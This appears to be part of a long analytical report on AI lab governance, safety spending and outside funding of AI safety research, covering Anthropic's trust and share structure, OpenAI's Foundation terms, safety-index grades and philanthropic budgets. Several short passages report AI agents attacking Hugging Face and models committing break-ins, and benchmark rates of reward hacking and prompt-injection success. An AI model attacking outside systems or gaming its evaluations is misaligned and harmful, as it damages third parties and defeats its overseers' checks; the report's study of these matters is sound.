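Accounts differ on how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that its new board hired attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The episode is good evidence that staff and a major investor can defeat a board, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a board stopped one dangerous product and explained why.

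Investors then asked for changes to the structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that, according to press reports, let investors ask for their money back if it did not convert its for-profit arm within two years. The next round, led by the Japanese group SoftBank in 2025, was worth up to $40 billion but could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was nearly as much as OpenAI's operating loss for that year. Even investors with no votes could press for a new structure, because the company needed more money from them.

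In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charitable assets and could have gone to court. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

The recapitalisation of October 2025 turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and replaced capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion, which also funds its grants. Microsoft held about 27 percent. The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

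- The Foundation appoints the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must sit outside the company's board.
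- OpenAI must tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, but their weakness is who applies them. Gioino reports that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company also help run it. Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School told her that Altman had selected the current board. He also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if its structure got in the way of a stock market listing.

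### Founder control without a safety duty

Meta and Alphabet also shield their managers from other shareholders, but without a trust or a public purpose. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61 percent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* groups Anthropic's Class F share with these supervoting shares, which companies usually defend as a way to plan for the long term.

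A founder's control of a company can support safety work if the founder wants it. Zuckerberg could fund a large safety programme at Meta even if other shareholders objected. But a founder can also overrule shareholders who ask for more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

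Anthropic's founders have the same kind of freedom, but they must also consider the company's purpose, and a trust picks most of the board. They have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. This reduces their personal gain from a higher share price, but it doesn't remove their interest in winning the AI race.

### A six-month delay

Suppose each company has a finished model that would sell well, and its testers want six months to determine whether the model conceals its aims. With a shortfall of about $5 billion a quarter, Anthropic would use about 5 percent of its cash during the delay, so it could afford to wait. The table shows who could force a delay or prevent one.

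| Company | Who decides | Who could sue | Who could replace the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Management, under a board with a majority chosen by the trust | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | The trust for most directors, the founders for the rest |
| OpenAI | Management and the board, though the Foundation's committee can halt a release | Holders of 2% of the shares; the attorneys general, if OpenAI breaks its terms | The Foundation |
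| Meta | Zuckerberg | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Nobody without Zuckerberg's votes |
| Alphabet | Management, under a board the founders' votes elect | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Page and Brin together |

If management wants to delay a release for safety reasons, it will probably be able to at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), which would make a lawsuit harder to win. OpenAI's shareholders would have an even weaker case, because its directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. They would also need far more stock than Anthropic's shareholders to sue over how directors balance those interests against the company's public purpose. The threshold is 2 percent, which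 was worth $10 billion at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation. Meta and Alphabet could argue in court that releasing an unsafe model would damage the business, and judges rarely second-guess that kind of decision.

If management at Meta or Alphabet wants to release a model at once, no one inside the company has both a duty to insist on a delay and the power to overrule the controlling founders.

Anthropic's trust could not order a delay or dismiss Dario Amodei directly. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to instruct or replace him, or remove them and elect others who would. The lab could release a model in a day, before the trust finished this process. Amodei and the other founders could meanwhile ask employees to help them overrule the trust. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to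 safety. A board committee on safety and risk might act sooner, but its two members are the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official, so it would rely heavily on the lab's own staff for technical advice.

OpenAI's structure provides the most direct power on paper, since the Foundation's committee can halt the release. OpenAI is also the only one of the four whose constitution contains a safety duty that public officials could go to court to defend. But the committee might never use its power if its members expected another staff revolt.

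### Giving way, or going too far

Critics say these structures hold only while they require no sacrifice. The Harvard Law Review survey argues that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially from its first commitments, and that a similar drift towards profit may be inevitable elsewhere. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its trust did not prevent this. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that just before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of abandoning its commitments. One signatory was Oliver Hart, who won the Nobel economics prize for work on contracts, including who should have control when a contract doesn't cover a situation.

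Fried and Reiter also warn that guardians may do too much. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the distributor the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the outcome they opposed. Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023, since the board's dismissal of Altman ended with him back in charge, and the most safety-minded staff eventually left to found possible competitors.

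Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and an ice cream licence is a poor model for a dangerous AI system, but the comparison explains why Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement. Trustees who know that others can remove them will push for what they want but stop before they provoke a crisis. That also makes the trust most likely to back down on a six-month delay when the delay is most expensive.

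Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticized Anthropic for, among other things, its weakened scaling policy and a newer safety framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. Amodei defended the company by listing the delay of Mythos, strict filters on biology questions, the clash with the Pentagon and a gift of 5 percent of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices involved sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

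Even if all those decisions were sacrifices, the trust may have had little to do with them. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA compares how the two labs responded to the Pentagon's demands in 2026. Anthropic refused, although its safeguards were less elaborate than those of OpenAI, which did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction, not the corporate form. In his view, a good structure cannot prevent a failure, but it can make one visible and expensive, which gives others a chance to respond.

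A six-month delay at one lab with guardians also does limited good if rivals use the time to overtake it. Fried and Reiter doubt that many companies will volunteer for guardians, noting that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who left senior posts at OpenAI to found their own companies, did not adopt them. Fan and Nguyen would therefore change corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board. That would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful company, but it would leave open who chooses the committee's members and what they could do if the staff threatened to walk out.

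## Safety spending in profitable parent companies and in investor-funded labs

AI labs almost never publish what they spend on safety, whether they are controlled by a trust, a nonprofit or a founder with extra votes. This makes it hard to check the premise that only profitable firms can sustain safety investment. If it were true, the labs inside Alphabet and Meta should do more safety work than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors and their own sales. A rough comparison based on staff counts, published research and expert grades gives the premise little support.

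### What the companies disclose

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety. It asked how many full-time technical staff worked on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not say how many people work on them.

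Profitable parent companies disclose a few figures, but not their budgets for making frontier models less dangerous. Alphabet reports research and development as one sum, about $61 billion in 2025, which also pays for work on search and phones. Members of Google DeepMind's main team on extreme risks wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. That is a good sign, but growth rates without a starting size don't show how large the team is.

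In its 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, over half of them full time. That work includes fairness, privacy and legal compliance as well as dangerous capabilities. A year earlier, according to the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members. The company said at the time that its overall spending on responsible AI was rising, so outsiders could not tell whether the work had shrunk or moved elsewhere.

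Meta has given by far the largest figure for safety spending. Mark Zuckerberg told a Senate committee in January 2024 that about 40,000 people at the company worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $20 billion on them since 2016. Most of that money went on policing social networks for scams, abuse and child exploitation, so the total is almost no guide to Meta's work on dangerous AI models. Amazon published a safety framework for its own frontier models in February 2025 but gave no staff number or budget for it.

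Investor-funded labs are no more open about their safety spending. The best-known estimate for OpenAI comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had already left the company. He told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He counted only staff who worked on the most extreme risks, so a count that included staff working on abuse filters and product testing would have been much higher.

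Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, is unusual in claiming that the whole company is a safety project. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion but had no product and had published no research or safety framework. Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that it had more research compute than a comparison of funding suggests, because larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. The company wants to build a superintelligence as well as make it safe, and outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of work apart, so they cannot tell how much of the $3 billion is safety investment.

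### The figures in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, at nearly 440 pages, is the most detailed financial document any investor-funded lab has published, but the figures reported from it do not include a safety budget. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists about a dozen of its most striking numbers, from compute commitments to code written per engineer, and none measures safety work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions a $200 million commitment, but that is for work with governments on how AI changes the economy.

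The largest sum with a public purpose is held in shares. Anthropic issued about 847 million of them to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary. At the final offer price of $83 a share, they were worth about $70 billion, although Anthropic has never had a profitable year. The shares aren't a safety budget, because owning them doesn't commit the subsidiary to any particular research.

Anthropic's accounts reveal little about its safety spending. Compute and infrastructure cost the company $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of its operating costs, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That total combines spending on training the next model with spending on experiments that test whether the model deceives its testers. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but Financial Express does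 not break that number down by type of work.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing how much it is willing to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal business to investors. If he is right, the lack of a safety spending figure is only weak evidence that the company spends little on safety. Companies have a reason to understate spending that brings in no sales when they are selling shares, and to overstate it when they are recruiting idealistic researchers.

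### OpenAI's 20 percent

One lab, OpenAI, did promise a measurable amount. On 5 July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. It set up a superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run many copies of it, which would not be possible without a great deal of compute.

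The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. Suppose Dunlin made the same promise when it had $100 million of compute, and its compute spending then tripled every year. Dunlin could keep the promise by giving its safety team $20 million of compute in total, or $5 million a year if it spread the sum evenly over four years. That would be 5 percent of Dunlin's compute in the first year, 1.7 percent in the second, 0.6 percent in the third and 0.2 percent in the fourth.

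By most accounts OpenAI did not meet even the narrow reading of its commitment. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its allocation never came close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had never explained how it would count the 20 percent. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

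Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year into the Superalignment team's four-year project. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its members to other research groups. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, who had briefly taken over OpenAI's alignment work. Some of the safety capacity OpenAI lost thus moved to another investor-funded lab.

The promise changed in August 2024, when Sam Altman wrote, after US senators asked about it, that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The new version seems to cover all of OpenAI's compute, not only what it had secured by 2023, but it is much easier to meet. "Safety efforts" can include filters against abuse and training a model to refuse bad requests, which any company with customers would pay for anyway. OpenAI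 has not shown how much compute it allocated under either version.

In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that Johannes Heidecke leads its Safety Systems group and Mia Glaese its Alignment group. The groups' projects include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight of models and work against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. One project, called Automating Alignment, seems to continue the original plan. In its answer, OpenAI did not say what share of its compute goes to this work. The company also closed two smaller teams that studied broader questions. It closed the one on its readiness for artificial general intelligence in October 2024 and the one called Mission Alignment in early 2026.

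The superalignment episode is the best single piece of evidence for the claim that loss-making labs cut work that doesn't bring in revenue, but it is less clear that the losses were to blame. OpenAI was not short of cash, since Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to it in January 2023, but it was short of chips, which ChatGPT's users and the next model both needed. A lab with a rich parent and the same shortage of chips would have had to make the same choice.

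### How the companies grade

The Future of Life Institute published its latest grades in July 2026. The last column shows how many technical safety research papers each company published from January 2023 to May 2026.

| Company | Who pays for it | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and sales | C+ | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | Investors and sales | C | 2.28 | 28 |
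| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | C | 2.01 | 40 |
| Meta | Its own profits | D+ | 1.32 | 9 |
| Z.ai | Investors and sales | D− | 0.88 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba | D− | 0.87 | 4 |
| xAI | SpaceX | F | 0.65 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund its founder runs | F | 0.47 | 0 |
| Mistral | Investors and sales | F | 0.33 | 0 |

Investors fund both the company at the top of the table and the one at the bottom. The labs of the three large profitable companies, Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, fall between them. Nine companies are too few for a statistical conclusion, but a strong link between a rich parent and a good grade would still be visible, and there is none in the table.

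Seven experts in AI research and governance assigned the grades after reading evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert graded only domains in their own field, using a fixed scale, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Institute staff averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

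This method's main weakness is that it grades only what companies reveal, so a lab that did excellent safety work in private would do badly. The institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims, and it could not assess their spending on protecting models from theft because they rarely disclose it. The method also gives information sharing and governance as much weight as risk assessment. With the letter grades converted to numbers, leaving out those two domains cuts Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind from about 0.6 points to about 0.4. Much of Anthropic's advantage therefore comes from openness and corporate structure, which are useful but don't cost much.

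The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so the experts did not know about OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in July, or about the break-ins by Anthropic's models that Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month. OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two companies, might have lost marks for these incidents. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the richest companies in the industry, are not in the index.

Even the leaders did poorly. On existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The institute criticizes Anthropic for, among other things, dropping its promise to pause, and it has similar complaints about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary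 system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Testing the models themselves avoids rewarding companies for good documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1 percent for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding less than 3 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

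Some of the gap on reward hacking may come from comparing a cheap, fast Google model with its rivals' flagships. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests independently and controls its findings. But its co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when an OpenAI model ranks first. Gray Swan also developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, which builds its own models, though one of Nvidia's models did worst on prompt injection. The mixed results suggest that a lab can be good at one kind of safety and bad at another, which a single ranking would not show.

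### Papers and profits

Counts of safety papers are closer to a measure of effort than grades are, because research takes staff and compute. Comparing papers published in 2025 with that year's operating results gives an awkward picture for the premise:

| Company | Operating result, 2025 ($ billion) | Safety papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5.2 (first nine months) | 20 |
| OpenAI | −20.9 | 9 |
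| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | +129 | 9 |
| Meta | +83 | 1 |

According to CNN Chile's figures, Anthropic lost about $2 for every dollar of revenue in the first nine months of that year. It still published more safety papers that year than any other company in the index has in a single year. OpenAI published as many safety papers as Google DeepMind, although their owners' financial results differed by about $150 billion.

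Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it. Both included work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and left out papers on hallucinations and documents describing particular models. Deciding which work qualifies takes judgement, and a short note counts as much as a year-long project. The counts also exclude work that labs don't publish.

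Publishing safety research is also advertising. Anthropic markets itself to customers and recruits as the careful lab, so some of its papers would have been worth writing for commercial reasons alone. This makes the papers weaker evidence that the lab makes commercial sacrifices for safety, but not weaker evidence that a lab with heavy losses can sustain the work.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It found few or no papers on how several AI systems behave together, designing systems to be safe from the start, or deliberately building misaligned models to study them. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect companies to gain much more reason to work on these later. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*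 (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and several universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use.

The findings suggest that profitable and unprofitable companies neglect similar subjects. If money were the main limit, Google DeepMind would probably be filling some of the gaps that OpenAI cannot afford to fill.

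### Late documents and closed teams

Google DeepMind has a rich parent company but has still been late to report safety tests. A system card, which some companies call a model card, reports the results of a new model's safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, published a short model card three weeks later, and followed with a fuller report at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google defended itself by saying the first release was experimental, but that label made little difference to members of the public who used the model that March.

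Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that the model card did not mention them. It also said it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Both statements are the companies' own assessments. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

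OpenAI has had similar lapses. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. It also told the institute that its latest model was in broad use inside the company before outside testers had finished their work on it. A lab worried about its models' behaviour on its own network should finish that testing first.

Google DeepMind has also become more careful about what it publishes. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had added layers of review and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategically important. Researchers told the newspaper that it had become harder to publish results that made Gemini look bad. The company still publishes a great deal, including a 145-page account of its approach to extreme risks, which came out that same month. It published seven safety papers in the first five months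 of 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025, so the stricter rules don't seem to have reduced its safety output, though they may have changed which results appear.

Commercial rivalry explains these rules better than a shortage of money does. Google could afford to publish its findings, but it had more to lose than before because a competitor could use them to build a better product.

Meta has repeatedly moved its safety work around while making record profits. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to the group building generative AI products. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at its long-standing research lab, but spared the new group building its most advanced models.

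Meta's grade rose from D to D+ between the last two editions of the index, and its rank from sixth to fourth. The company gave outside testers access to its Muse Spark model before release, published a detailed safety report on it, and offered rewards to people who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta's profits were already high before this improvement, so they do not explain it. By then, Meta had resumed competing to build the most capable models, and laws such as California's SB 53 had begun to require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

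SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates AI companies' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22 and Google DeepMind 20. The raters asked whether each document identified risks properly, set measurable limits and said who was responsible. Because they rated what companies wrote, a company could raise its score at little expense by improving the document. Several of the companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

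### Ten percent of Anthropic's research compute

If Anthropic had spent an extra tenth of its non-customer compute on safety research in the first half of 2026, that would have meant about $650 million more for the research. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the company's total bill for compute and infrastructure was $8.95 billion. Gan estimates from one frontier lab's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending. At 27 percent, Anthropic would have spent about $6.5 billion on everything else.

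| Compared with | Amount ($ billion) | $650 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's operating loss, first half of 2026 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Anthropic's free cash flow, first half of 2026 | 3.45 | 19% |
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | 16.29 | 4% |
| Alphabet's operating profit in an average half of 2025 | 64.5 | 1% |
| Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, September 2026 | 131.9 | 0.5% |

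The programme would nearly double Anthropic's operating loss to about $1.3 billion, which looks reckless, but the expense looks trivial next to the cash Anthropic had in September, before the share sale. Alphabet could fund the same programme with less than two days' operating profit each half-year.

The first row assumes that Anthropic would buy additional compute. Since it was short of machines, it would more likely have taken them from capability research, which would have slowed the next model but left its accounts unchanged. Alphabet's lab faces the same tradeoff because Google's customers and its Gemini models also compete for a limited number of chips.

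Staff are much cheaper than compute. If a safety researcher costs $2 million a year in pay and overheads, which is probably an overestimate, 300 of them would cost $600 million a year. That is under 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about half a percent of Alphabet's 2025 operating profit. Payroll is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for either company, though hiring 300 good people might be difficult.

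At this scale, cost rules out very little, and what a company can afford is a poor guide to what it spends. Alphabet and Meta could each pay for the programme many times over, yet Meta published only one safety paper in 2025. Judging by the economic models, a company spends extra money on safety only if it values more safety above the next best use of that money, and profit alone does not create that preference.

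The people in charge of a lab probably matter more than its source of funding. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and they recruited researchers who cared about the subject. The company would struggle to keep those researchers if it closed their teams. A lab's reputation can also add to its capacity for safety research, as it did when Jan Leike moved to Anthropic. Mistral is also investor-funded, but its leaders have at times dismissed extreme risks, according to the index's reviewers, who gave it the lowest grade.

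Lack of money could still matter to smaller companies. For Safe Superintelligence, $650 million would be more than a fifth of everything it had raised by late 2025. Lack of money would also matter to a large lab whose investors stopped funding it, but that has not happened yet. OpenAI and Anthropic raised record sums in every year the tables above cover, so the weaker claim, that unprofitable labs will cut their safety budgets in the first hard year, remains untested.

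## Who pays for safety research outside the companies

Technology fortunes pay for most of the safety research done outside the labs. The researchers work at nonprofits and universities, and their funders publish far more about their budgets than the labs do. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a small grantmaking platform, estimates what thirteen funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026:

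| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna (Facebook) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | OpenAI shares |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Private capital |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
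| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn (Skype) and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Various |
| Total, with some double counting | about 570 | about 1,850 | |

The total roughly triples in a year, but it is imprecise because some of the money appears twice, when one funder passes it to another. The 2026 column also mixes money spent with money promised. Coefficient's approvals this year include $160 million for the new alignment organisation Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Much of that will be spent after 2026.

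Coefficient Giving's own, narrower count shows the same trend. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new researchers in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### Old fortunes and an early bet

Facebook co-founder Moskovitz and his wife, Tuna, still supply most of Coefficient's money. Late in 2025 he had about $11 billion and the couple's foundation held roughly $10 billion more, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Coefficient gave away over $1 billion that year across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. Just over $200 million of that came from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Moskovitz also paid for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, so one family's decisions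 affect at least three rows of the table.

These fortunes mostly predate the AI boom. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found it striking that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for years, and that AI's growing prominence had brought in few new donors. This suggests that AI profits were not yet paying for much outside research in 2026.

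Several of the older funders did buy into a lab early, though. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Anthropic's announcement also listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which has since become Macroscopic, as investors. Schmidt is the former Google chief executive, and his foundation is one of the five smaller funders. So at least five of the thirteen funders either invested in that round themselves or have a principal donor who did.

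Astralis is an exception. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments, and says no single donor dominates its fund.

### What governments spend

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best-funded government body of its kind. It started with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million (about US$85 million) a year. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year.

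That adds up to a little over $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient committed in one month. The figures are one to two years old, but even double the amount would be only about a ninth of the philanthropic total for 2026.

The British institute can do more than its budget suggests, because it can use public supercomputers and labs let it test models before release. But money affects whether it can keep the staff who do the testing. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government institutes have struggled to retain staff. He also said that Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. Redwood was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

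### How shares become grants

An AI lab's shareholders can become rich enough to fund safety research before the lab makes a profit. OpenAI lost a lot of money in 2025, yet its Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion that October because investors expected profits later. Funding from this source therefore depends on the lab's share price.

The Foundation, which also appoints OpenAI's directors, said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against AI's risks. In mid-2026 it planned to invest more than $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1 percent of its stake in OpenAI at the 2025 valuation. Manifund cites a report that the Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September, and that the $1 billion target counts approved agreements, not money paid out. The resilience programme covers biological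 and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. In June the Foundation was finalising over $130 million of resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Only three people on the resilience team had been publicly named.

Anthropic's shares reach charity by several routes, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out the terms of each. The values below use the price on 23 November, $87.64 a share:

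| Route | Value ($ billion) | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 74 | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | about 21 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of those pledges | about 49 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | about 118 | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic matches charitable share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. A longer-serving employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore sends 4,000 to charity, worth $332,000 at the offer price. The matching programme led to the $2.0 billion charge in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts.

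The pledge by Anthropic's founders is the largest and least certain potential source of outside funding. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at the last private price. Three weeks later, it was worth $112 billion at the offer price. But Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

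The November listing gave these shares a market price, but most holders could not sell all of them immediately. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 percent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most need a trading plan that sets the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. A general lock-up on sales lasts up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, and the founders' lock-up lasts up to a year. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot give away most of their shares before spring either.

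Even then, the money may not reach a researcher for years. Many donors use donor-advised funds, accounts that give them a tax deduction when they put the shares in and let them choose the charities later. American law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum amount each year.

### How much of it will go to safety

Roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares are meant for public purposes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, but those purposes are much broader than safety research. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It says the Public Benefit Fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people, such as workers who lose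 out to AI. Anthropic also owns the fund outright, so the fund would be an odd source of money for anyone whose job is to criticise the company.

Employees are a likelier source, since some of them joined because they worried about AI, though many care more about global health or animal welfare. If donors give away 10 percent of the $70 billion in pledges and matches each year and a fifth of that goes to AI safety, the field gets $1.4 billion a year, about three quarters of its total expected 2026 funding. If they give 5 percent and a twentieth goes to safety, it gets $175 million a year. Berger assumed the 10 percent rate when he told Smith that the AI listings could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

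*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a similar scenario model. It starts from an estimate that the AI boom will create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets, then adjusts for shares that donors cannot yet sell, slow giving and competing causes. The $370 billion total is easier to estimate than what donors will choose to fund, which is mostly guesswork.

### Compute, credits and Nvidia's gift

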